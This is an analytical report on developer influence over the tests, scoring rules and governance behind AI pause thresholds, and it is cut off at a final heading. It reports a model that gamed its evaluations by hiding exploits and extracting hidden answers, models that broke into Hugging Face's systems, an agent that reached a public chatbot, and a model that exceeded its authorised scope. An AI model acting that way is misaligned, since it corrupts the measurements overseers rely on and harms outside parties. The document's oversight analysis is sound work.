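# Developer influence over the technical standards that would define AI pause thresholds

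## What a pause threshold is made of, and who writes each part

A pause threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a company must stop developing or deploying an AI model until it has met some condition. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies pledged to define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they intended to define such thresholds too. Both pledges call for input from a range of trusted actors.

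Developers have since written many of the thresholds themselves. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy in which the company sets its own thresholds and commits to certain steps when they are reached. But a threshold has no effect until someone chooses a test, runs it, counts the results and announces that a model has crossed it. Each task needs its own rules, and developers write many of those too.

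### The chain from a feared harm to a halt

One fear is that a person with no scientific training could use an AI model to make a dangerous pathogen. Getting from that fear to a stopped training run takes eight decisions.

A harm can have a threshold only if someone lists it. The frameworks from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic list largely the same harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Raman and colleagues object that these lists leave out slower damage, such as large-scale discrimination.

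The threshold then expresses the harm in words or as a number, for instance "the model gives a novice substantial help". It can be a level of risk, a capability, or an amount of computing power used in training. OpenAI has also proposed common limits based on log-perplexity, a model's average prediction error per token of text. Thresholds often use capability, although Raman and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy for risk. Direct estimates of the risk of rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range, which makes it hard to set a single cutoff. The word "substantial" also requires a baseline. A new model may help a novice much more than a library would, but only a little more than the models already on sale. If a developer uses those models as the baseline, a series of releases could add a great deal of help without any one of them counting as "substantial".

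The next part is the test, or dangerous-capability evaluation. It might be a set of exam questions, a session in which experts try to extract harmful help, or a study that measures how much better people perform with the model than without it. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, cites evidence that changing only the phrasing of benchmark questions can substantially alter results.

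Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do, through better prompts, software tools, extra training on the task, or more computing power. Paskov and colleagues report that these choices can meaningfully change a result and that, when they wrote, no protocol governed them. Their example is Llama 3, Meta's openly released model. Meta tested how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content with its safeguards in place, but a user can remove those cheaply by fine-tuning. The result therefore showed little about what the model would do without them.

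A scoring convention turns test runs into a result. Whoever writes it decides how many attempts the model gets, whether a half-finished task earns credit, and what to do with runs that crashed or in which the model cheated. Paskov and colleagues point to an experiment in which ten runs of the same science benchmark gave noticeably different scores, so the same model could cross a threshold if scored by its best run but not if scored by its average.

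The safety margin is the gap between the test result at which a developer acts and the level it considers dangerous. Raman and colleagues want margins wide enough to absorb errors in estimating the risk and in judging the safeguards. A margin also has to cover growth between tests. If a capability doubles every four months and the developer tests every six, the capability grows about 2.8-fold between tests, which is more than a twofold margin can cover.

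Someone then has to declare the result, whether a company executive, a board, an outside evaluator or a regulator. Test evidence is often ambiguous, and whoever has the authority to call it ambiguous can also ask for another month of testing.

The last part is the resumption condition, which sets what the developer must show before it may continue. A pause could last for months if the condition requires safeguards that an outside team has failed to break, but it could end the same day if the condition requires only safeguards that the company judges adequate.

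Whoever writes any one of these links can change when a halt occurs without changing the published threshold or falsifying anything. For example, a tester might use plain prompts instead of elaborate ones, or an analyst might drop the invalid runs, and a reasonable person could defend either choice.

### How late a lenient measurement makes the halt

Simple arithmetic converts such choices into time. Suppose that the quantity behind a threshold doubles every D months, so that a starting value q₀ grows to q₀ × 2^(t/D) after t months. A test that understates the quantity by a factor k reports only 1/k of the true value. The reported value reaches the threshold once the true value has grown to k times the threshold, and growth by a factor of k takes

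delay = D × log₂(k) months.

Understating a capability by a factor of k has the same effect as multiplying the threshold by k, but a reader of the policy would notice only the higher threshold. Errors at separate steps in the measurement multiply, so the delays they cause add up. If weak elicitation, a strict scoring rule and an easy-to-miss flaw in the test each halve the measured capability, then k is 8 and the pause comes three doubling times late, which is a year if the capability doubles every four months.

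The factors can be much larger than that. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit independent of the companies whose models it tests, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that Sol cheated more than any other public model it had run on the same test software. In some runs, Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated these runs.

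| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Delay against the highest reading, if D = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | at least 18.3 months |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | at least 7.7 months |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | – |

The last column is an illustration that assumes a doubling time of four months. The UK AI Security Institute reported 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires 80% success instead of 50%. The ratio of 270 to 11.3 is about 24, or 4.6 doublings, which take about 18 months at four months each. Under a law that halts development at a horizon of 270 hours, Sol would have crossed the threshold in June 2026 if cheating runs count as successes.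 If they count as failures and growth continues at the same pace, a model would reach 270 hours around the end of 2027. With a doubling time of seven months, the gap would be 32 months.

METR calls none of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's ability, and 270 hours is far outside the range in which it trusts its tasks. Even the standard method gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold spread that corresponds to a year by the same arithmetic. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

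METR counts cheating as failure for a good reason: a model that copies the hidden answer has not done the task. This is less clearly right for a pause threshold, because a model that finds files its testers meant to hide has shown a skill that someone worried about cyberattacks would want recorded. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so whoever writes those also affects the score.

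METR disclosed limits on its independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR says it had an informal understanding that the review covered only confidentiality and intellectual property, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries the same notice.

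METR still concluded that Sol did not meet the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. Because its own measurement was in doubt, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So an outside evaluator made the judgement, but OpenAI had written the threshold and supplied part of the evidence.

### One model, two harnesses

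Elicitation can matter as much as scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, all of which humans can solve. It does not test for dangerous skills, but it offers an unusually clean comparison of test conditions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

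The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can see and remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of losing them. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", but 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort. A rule that triggers a pause at 80% would have halted Astra if it was tested on the Provider Adapter, but not on the Standard harness.

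OpenAI had complained about the benchmark some weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after the company's engineers retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use the settings of the product people buy. ARC Prize uses one harness to compare models under identical minimal conditions and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. It now reports both results with labels, but press coverage does not always keep the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside a 7.8% for Sol that came from the Standard harness.

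The second question is usually the relevant one for a pause threshold, because the fear is about what a model can do when skilled people use it. Here the developer knew best how to get the most out of its model and had good reason to tell people. If a high score would stop its business, the company would still have that knowledge but much less reason to look for two settings that triple the result.

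### Who publishes the rules

Rules for these links appear in four kinds of document, which differ in legal status and in who has a say in writing them.

A standards body, such as ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) or the European CEN-CENELEC, issues technical standards through a formal procedure of committees, comments and votes. Following them is voluntary unless a law attaches consequences. European law does so for harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the law. An industry forum is an association of companies that publishes shared practices without that procedure. It can publish as soon as its members agree, and outsiders have no vote.

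A code of practice, in the European sense, is guidance drawn up under a public authority to show companies how to meet a legal duty. The European AI Office has that task for general-purpose AI models. According to Raman and colleagues, the second draft of its code, from December 2024, asked developers to state the conditions under which they would not proceed. A public code can therefore let the company set the actual threshold. A company can also adopt and amend its own policy without outside consent.

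These documents draw on one another. A scoring convention can start as one laboratory's habit, appear in a forum's shared guidance, and then reach a standards committee as established practice, by which point people may find it hard to remember that someone chose it.

### Capture by pressure, information and shared outlook

Capture is the steering of a rule or rule-maker toward the interests of those it regulates. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version in 1971, arguing that an industry acquires regulation, which then mostly serves that industry. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the theory and the evidence that followed, including work on coercive pressure, lobbying with information, and the "revolving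 door" of staff moving between government and companies. His definition is very wide. As quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention, which would include an honest letter pointing out a mistake.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition of capture that suits thresholds better. It requires both an outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that caused that outcome through an identifiable mechanism. This excludes good advice from a company and bad rules that industry did not influence. Moss and Carpenter, who edited a book on preventing capture, add that it comes in degrees, so finding that developers influenced a standard does not establish how much they distorted it.

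Companies can influence officials in three ways. The first is pressure, through lobbying, donations, threats or the prospect of a well-paid job. The second is information: a company can withhold facts, overwhelm officials with them, or decide which questions and metrics everyone discusses. The third is shared outlook. Officials and company staff who attend the same events and admire the same people may come to find the same assumptions natural, without anyone pushing them. Information looks like the most important of the three for the steps that connect a harm to a pause, because choices about elicitation and scoring are technical, numerous and mostly invisible from outside. AI meets all the conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* lists as making a sector prone to capture: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the firms, and concentrated resources.

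Evidence on how this works in AI policy is still thin. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with experts from government, academia and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer presented a table of influence mechanisms, invited additions, and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and the management of information in 9. Because the experts saw the list before they answered and were not selected at random, the counts reflect these experts' concerns and don't measure how often each mechanism is used.

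One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, complained that companies promote metrics that are misleading proxies for the harm in question. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to debating the military with the military's own statistics. The staffer also thought that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which would impose new costs on their rivals but not on them. A think-tank executive worried that voluntary company policies set the agenda for later regulation. Interviewees also noted that industry has more resources for standards committees than anyone else, though only one suspected companies of deliberately slowing the committees down.

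Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues caution against claiming that it was. University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes a later project that used stronger language. Researchers from four universities identified 27 established patterns of "corporate capture" using news articles about large AI events. News coverage favours conflict and contains little about scoring conventions, so this work is weaker evidence about standards than about politics.

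### Should developers hold the pen?

The first argument for having developers write parts of a threshold is their expertise. Wei and colleagues themselves consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge and insight into what happens inside the companies. In the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, for example, OpenAI's engineers knew which settings held their model back.

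A related argument concerns access. METR could test a version of Sol without its guardrails and read the model's raw reasoning because OpenAI provided both. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company that its monitoring had detected, which no outsider could have found alone.

Setting standards can also take too long. Paskov and colleagues want standards for AI evaluations but warn that rigid ones could do harm. New capabilities can appear abruptly, and a benchmark loses its value when its questions leak into training data. If a committee takes years to agree on a test, the test may no longer work by the time the committee finishes.

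It also matters who would write the rules instead of developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central government regulator could also be captured, even without corruption, and that AI companies would not be the only ones trying to capture it. AI may threaten the livelihoods of lawyers, doctors, educators and media companies, and a threshold written under their influence might halt development for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe.

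However, the company that writes the test has a conflict of interest, because it would also bear the losses from a halt. Even honest staff, choosing among ten defensible options at each of eight links, may more often pick the one that lets work continue. The delay formula shows how little bias is needed to postpone a pause. Outsiders would also struggle to notice the bias, because showing that a test understated a model's capabilities usually takes a better test, and the people best placed to build one work for the developer.

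Developers can contribute their expertise without having the final say. A developer can explain how to elicit its model's best performance, and somebody else can write the rule that requires it. Paskov and colleagues propose roughly this arrangement for Europe, where a vetted group of independent researchers, housed in the EU AI Act's institutions, would maintain and update evaluation standards, and developers would commit to supporting its work. Raman and colleagues want companies, governments and civil society to set thresholds through joint deliberation. The weakness of both plans is that independent authors would still depend on the developer for access, and the developer could attach terms to it, as METR's notice shows.

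Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether outsiders can check the work. If a regulator can rerun a company's test with its own prompts and scoring rule, a biased convention will show up as a difference between the two results, and it matters less who wrote the original. Without such checks, whoever writes the convention more or less decides the result. Paskov and colleagues ask for these checks by including reproducibility and portability (how easily another institution can run the same evaluation) among their requirements.

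One survey comes close to asking experts who should set thresholds. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) asked specialists to rate 27 measures against four kinds of risk. One was "intolerable risk thresholds", defined as red lines "set by a third-party, such as a standardisation organisation or regulator", and preparations to halt development and deployment immediately after a breach. Between 51% and 78% of the specialists, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that this measure would reduce the risk effectively, and 97% considered the measure technically feasible.

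This is a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because respondents rated third-party authorship and the halt as a single package, and the survey offered no developer-written threshold for comparison. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. They also warn that rating a measure as effective does not mean supporting its adoption. Of the 303 experts they approached, 76 completed the survey. Industry made up 17.2% of the target group but only 7.9% of those who answered, about six people, so the survey provides very little evidence of developers' own views.

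The written comments showed more doubt than the percentages did. Several experts expected trouble in defining workable thresholds, especially for diffuse harms such as bias. Others predicted a box-ticking exercise, or doubted that a company would stop after breaching a threshold if its competitors kept going.

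## Thresholds that developers write, test and revise for themselves

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in 2024. A comparison by METR (2025) found capability thresholds in all three companies' policies. METR's later *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with frontier safety policies by the end of 2025.

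The consequences of reaching a threshold differ from company to company. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would treat "double the rate of progress" as a sign that its models had crossed it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can find flaws of every severity, unknown to the software's makers, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal. In either case, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

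Each company tests its own models against these thresholds and decides what the results mean.

| Decision | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | Its own experts, with no tests fixed in advance | Its own team; an internal Safety Advisory Group can order deeper tests |
| Judging the result | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation |
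| Checking the judgement | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case leans heavily on risks that rivals already pose | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
| Amending the text | Board, in consultation with the trust | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation |

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. Anthropic's trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors, has a somewhat stronger position. It can demand an outside review of any of the company's risk reports, and it approves the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential information. But Anthropic must obtain such a review only when a report covers a model past the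 research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model is past that threshold.

OpenAI's written rules for elicitation are fairly demanding. Testers should use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best software tools available, and they should treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The automated tests also have preset scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. The final decision, though, rests on "holistic judgment", and the Critical definition leaves open how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" system must be. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a British government recommendation that thresholds consist of "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information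 would agree on whether a model had met one. OpenAI's Critical definition probably doesn't meet that standard for any model close to the threshold.

### How the pledge to pause changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy required testers to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, run their tests every three months, and keep a sixfold buffer between the models they tested and the level of concern. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic removed the compute figure and the buffer, and required tests every six months or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. It also stopped naming tests in advance and instead required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

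In its update log for the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted falling short of the first version in four ways. One round of tests came three days late. Staff had replaced the autonomy tasks that the policy specified. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and the tests in one area had not been designed around the sixfold buffer. Anthropic responded to the weak elicitation by tracking such gaps, and to the other three shortfalls by changing the relevant rule.

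Each change has a sensible defence. The three-month cycle pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones, and a test named in advance can become outdated. Anthropic also judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. But in 2025, people no longer had a number they could use to judge whether the company had tried hard enough to elicit a dangerous skill.

Until 2026, the central promise of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was that the company would deploy or store a model only if it was far from every threshold or had the safeguards required for any threshold it had crossed. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, separated Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Making strong safety arguments at each threshold became one of the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

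The pledge to pause now applies only in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation in which stopping would hurt it most.

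Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument has force, since a rule that removes only the company that follows it does little for anyone else. But it also gives the company a reason to continue whenever it judges a competitor to be close, and outsiders will rarely have the information to challenge that judgement. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, which leaves the decision to its discretion.

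People have since disagreed about how much Anthropic gave up. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that Anthropic had plainly presented the earlier policy as unconditional, so making it depend on rivals was a massive change. The new policy supports the commenter, describing the old one as a commitment to bring risk down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

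Fewer rules now limit what Anthropic decides, but the rewrite requires the company to explain its decisions more fully. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and say why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. A revision in April 2026 gave the trust its power over outside reviews.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has said that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds similar provisions in several companies' policies. GovAI considers it generally sensible to assess how much risk a model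 adds to a baseline, but the baseline here is a competitor's weakest behaviour. Two companies that both followed OpenAI's rule could not keep lowering their requirements indefinitely in response to each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. A third company without such a rule could still give both of them grounds to lower their requirements.

The clause appears to have remained in place well into 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with new laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Its August announcement that it would revise the Preparedness Framework does not mention the clause.

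### Doubling the rate of AI progress

Anthropic will consider its automated-research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI has automated AI research. Anthropic defines what counts as dramatic acceleration.

Progress must run at twice the baseline rate. AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly growth factor. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by g, then a year at r times the normal rate multiplies it by

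g^r,

and the threshold sits at r = 2. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, which gives g = 9. At double the rate, the year's gain would be 81-fold. Anthropic stresses that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling an input need not double the output.

The baseline is either the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research or the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without them, whichever is faster. Version 3.0 had a simpler test, which was whether AI could compress two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Outsiders can look up that earlier progress but not the rate Anthropic expects, which can also change. If a company bought enough hardware to raise its expected growth from 9-fold to 16-fold a year,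 the threshold would rise from 81-fold to 256-fold.

Finally, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February. In April it specified that "doubling" referred to aggregate progress and not to researchers' output, a point readers had found ambiguous. In July it addressed the case in which AI tools greatly speed up research while something else, such as a hardware shortage, slows it down. The pace of progress can be written as r = h × a, where a is the effect of AI and h is the effect of everything else. If h has fallen to one half and a is 2, then r is 1, so AI has doubled the speed of research but the overall pace is unchanged. Anthropic decided that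 this would *not* cross the threshold. With h at one half, a would have to be 4 for r to reach 2.

Its reason is that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is little sign of that. This reasoning is coherent but fits badly with some safeguards Anthropic recommends at the same threshold. The policy warns that at this point AI systems might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. That danger depends on how much of the work AI does, which is closer to a than to r. A separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers part of the gap.

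Anthropic also dropped a lower threshold. In March 2025 it had split its research threshold into two levels, and the lower one, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had done so, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The July 2026 text has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says in it that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

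The timing looks bad, but the practical loss was smaller than it seems. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

Outsiders could check only part of this. Anyone can track public test scores and notice if new models start to improve twice as fast. That would be evidence about r, but with a lag, because a company uses its best models internally before it releases them. Attributing the change to AI would require internal records of staff numbers, hardware, experiments and the share of work that AI systems did. Estimating the rate of progress without AI is even harder, because no laboratory runs a second research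 programme without AI for comparison. An outsider might therefore be able to show that progress had not doubled, but could hardly prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold if the company denied it.

OpenAI's framework sets a different threshold for the same danger. One sign that self-improvement has reached its Critical level is a generational advance, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. That is a fivefold acceleration against a fixed year, whereas Anthropic requires a twofold acceleration against a baseline that can move. A lab working at three times its 2024 pace could therefore be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's.

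### What stopped work at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has provided the strongest evidence so far that a company will sometimes declare that its model has met a threshold the company itself wrote. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on new evaluations and expert assessments, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level.

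Applying the Critical label placed a heavy burden on OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much compute as the inference it monitored, and many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. A company that read every ambiguous result in its own favour would have waited for more evidence. But the label also had some benefit for OpenAI, because it advertised how capable the model was.

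The halt was narrower than a reader of the framework might have expected. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when Astra arrived. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was in progress, and two weeks later OpenAI made its designation under the old text. A defender could answer that OpenAI specified the safeguards on 7 August, when it announced the stricter controls, so work that met them could continue. The wording permits this reading because it requires only that OpenAI specify a standard, not that anyone outside the company approve it. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize"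 the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do.

Of the company's halts that year, this is the only one that clearly began with a written threshold. In July, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by immediately pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. No threshold had given warning of the break-in. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, the level on its own scale at which it would stop development.

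In August OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it says it restarted on 28 August. The company cited the Hugging Face incident, the Astra evidence and rapid progress in its research. A threshold therefore contributed to the decision, but OpenAI chose the length and scope of the pause itself, since nothing in its framework prescribes two weeks or a pause for models other than the one that crossed the threshold. Before starting the large run, OpenAI wanted more evidence that the model would behave as intended, whereas its Critical thresholds all describe what a model is able to do.

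InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account that draws on TechCrunch, links the September pause to a further series of security failures, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman later wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". Their account of the pause mentioned neither an incident nor a threshold.

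OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. A test result seems to have stopped this release, but the test measured the model's behaviour, and the framework sets no Critical level for that. It is unclear whether OpenAI had set a pass mark beforehand.

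Anthropic's one reported halt also looks discretionary. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and had made the decision independently of any security incident.

OpenAI stopped several times, sometimes when its rules did not require it, which counts against the simple view that companies write thresholds loosely so that they never need to stop. But a company that pauses at its own discretion can also resume when it chooses, and competitors cannot tell what would make it pause again. OpenAI has started to turn some of this practice into rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would make every large training run the trigger, rather than a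 level of capability, so a weak capability test could no longer postpone the check. In November the company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not require the group's agreement.

### Did nine of twelve companies move their thresholds?

The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* makes a much broader accusation at the top. It says that nine of the twelve leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". That sentence cites no study and doesn't explain how the companies were counted.

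Both numbers appear in METR's work, but there they count companies with published policies, not thresholds that had moved. METR counted twelve such companies, nine of which it had added to its original three. The match may be a coincidence, and it does not show where the newspaper's figure comes from. Until someone produces the underlying count, the claim is not good evidence about the industry.

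Counting how often developers have moved their thresholds would be difficult, because it depends on what counts as "moving". When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from its tracked risks, saying that such harms did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also defined its High level for biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, which keeps the baseline from rising with each release. Anthropic raised some requirements and relaxed others, occasionally in the same update. These changes go in different directions, and it is not obvious that competition caused all of them.

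Companies can also change how a threshold applies without editing it. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a coding model that scored 71.9% on MASK, a test of whether models lie, although xAI had set a limit for that test. xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Model Republic objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent. A count based on comparing old and new documents would miss this case. Model Republic considers Anthropic's rewrite more important, because current laws cannot deal with a company that changes its own rules.

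Systematic reviews assess only what the policies contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the research group SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The reviewers adapted them from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The weights reflect the reviewers' judgement, but the criteria are published, so readers can see why one framework ranks above another. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced its framework less than three months after the review appeared in December 2025.

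Pistillo, who works at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, had collected the main criticisms of the earlier frameworks that January. Researchers complained that the thresholds were too vague to work as triggers, that the policies left out whole kinds of risk, and that outsiders could not verify compliance or compare companies. As an example of vagueness, he cited "meaningfully improved assistance" from OpenAI's first framework. OpenAI's 2025 text changed this to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and added the 2021 baseline and a definition of the novice who receives the help. The new text specifies more precisely whom to test and what to compare them with, but OpenAI still decides how much help is "meaningful".

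## The Frontier Model Forum's shared evaluation and threshold reports

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 for companies that build the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined later, and a February 2026 forum report lists all six as members. The forum calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit". Its three mandates are to identify best practices and "support standards development", to advance research, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Three of its members also plan a separate standards body.

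The forum's technical reports start from what its members already do. Its 2026 report on cyber risk, for instance, draws on "expert discussions among FMF member firms". Outsiders contribute mainly through their published work. For its report on testing, the forum drew on guidance from the British and American government AI institutes, a RAND working paper, METR's advice on elicitation and the recommendations of a California working group. In later reports, the forum also invites readers to email comments.

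### Tests and margins without numbers

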